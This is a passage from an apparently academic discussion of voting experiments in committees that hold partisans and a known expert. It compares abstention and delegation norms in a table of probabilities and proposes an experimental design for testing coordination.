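None of these experiments tested the game that Dhillon and colleagues analyse, which has known partisans, a known expert and a fixed number of each. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey included known partisans, but nobody knew how many voters were informed. Morton and Tyran included known experts but no partisans. Mooers and colleagues also included no partisans, and their experts were wrong 30% of the time.

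The missing combination matters because habits that work in one setting can fail badly in another. The table covers several ways the four non-experts in the committee of nine could behave, assuming that the states are equally likely and signals are right with probability 0.6.

| What the non-experts do | Probability of a right decision |
|---|---|
| All abstain | 0.5 |
| Each abstains with probability 1/2 and otherwise votes sincerely | 0.669 |
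| All vote sincerely | 0.725 |
| Each abstains after signal a and votes B after signal b | 0.898 |
| Each delegates to the expert with probability 1/2 and otherwise votes sincerely | 0.909 |
| All delegate to the expert | 1 |

The norm of abstaining to let the expert decide gives the worst result in the table, although it worked well for Morton and Tyran's groups when the information gap was large. The partisans give A a two-vote lead and the expert has only one vote, so A always wins. Here the non-experts would need to behave more like the participants who voted against the computer's partisans. No experiment has shown whether non-experts would abstain or vote against the partisans when a committee contains both an obvious expert and partisans whose lead has to be cancelled.

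Frequent delegation, however, would help this committee. It did harm in Mooers and colleagues' experiments because the group lost information it needed from the members who delegated. When the expert knows the state, the group doesn't need the other members' information, and every delegated vote also helps to overcome the partisans. A non-expert who thinks only about herself and the expert would therefore reach the right answer here, even though she ignored most of the game.

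An experiment on this committee would need only five participants at a time, since a computer could play the four partisans. Its designers would have to decide whether to keep the same five together from round to round. After each round, Mooers and colleagues reassigned the role of expert and, in sessions with more than one group, formed new groups at random, so it was practically impossible for participants to settle into different roles. That suits a test of symmetric equilibria, but members of a standing committee can learn from experience that two particular members vote B and the other two abstain. Comparing fixed groups with reshuffled ones would show how much that experience helps. Giving the non-experts visible seat numbers would test whether a ranking is enough for strangers to coordinate.

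To test whether groups can escape the worst equilibrium, the experimenters would also have to lead them into it first. They could begin with rounds in which state a is almost certain, so that voting A becomes a habit, and then make the two states equally likely. In about half the remaining rounds, the non-experts would see the expert vote B and be outvoted. B could win only if at least three of them changed their votes.
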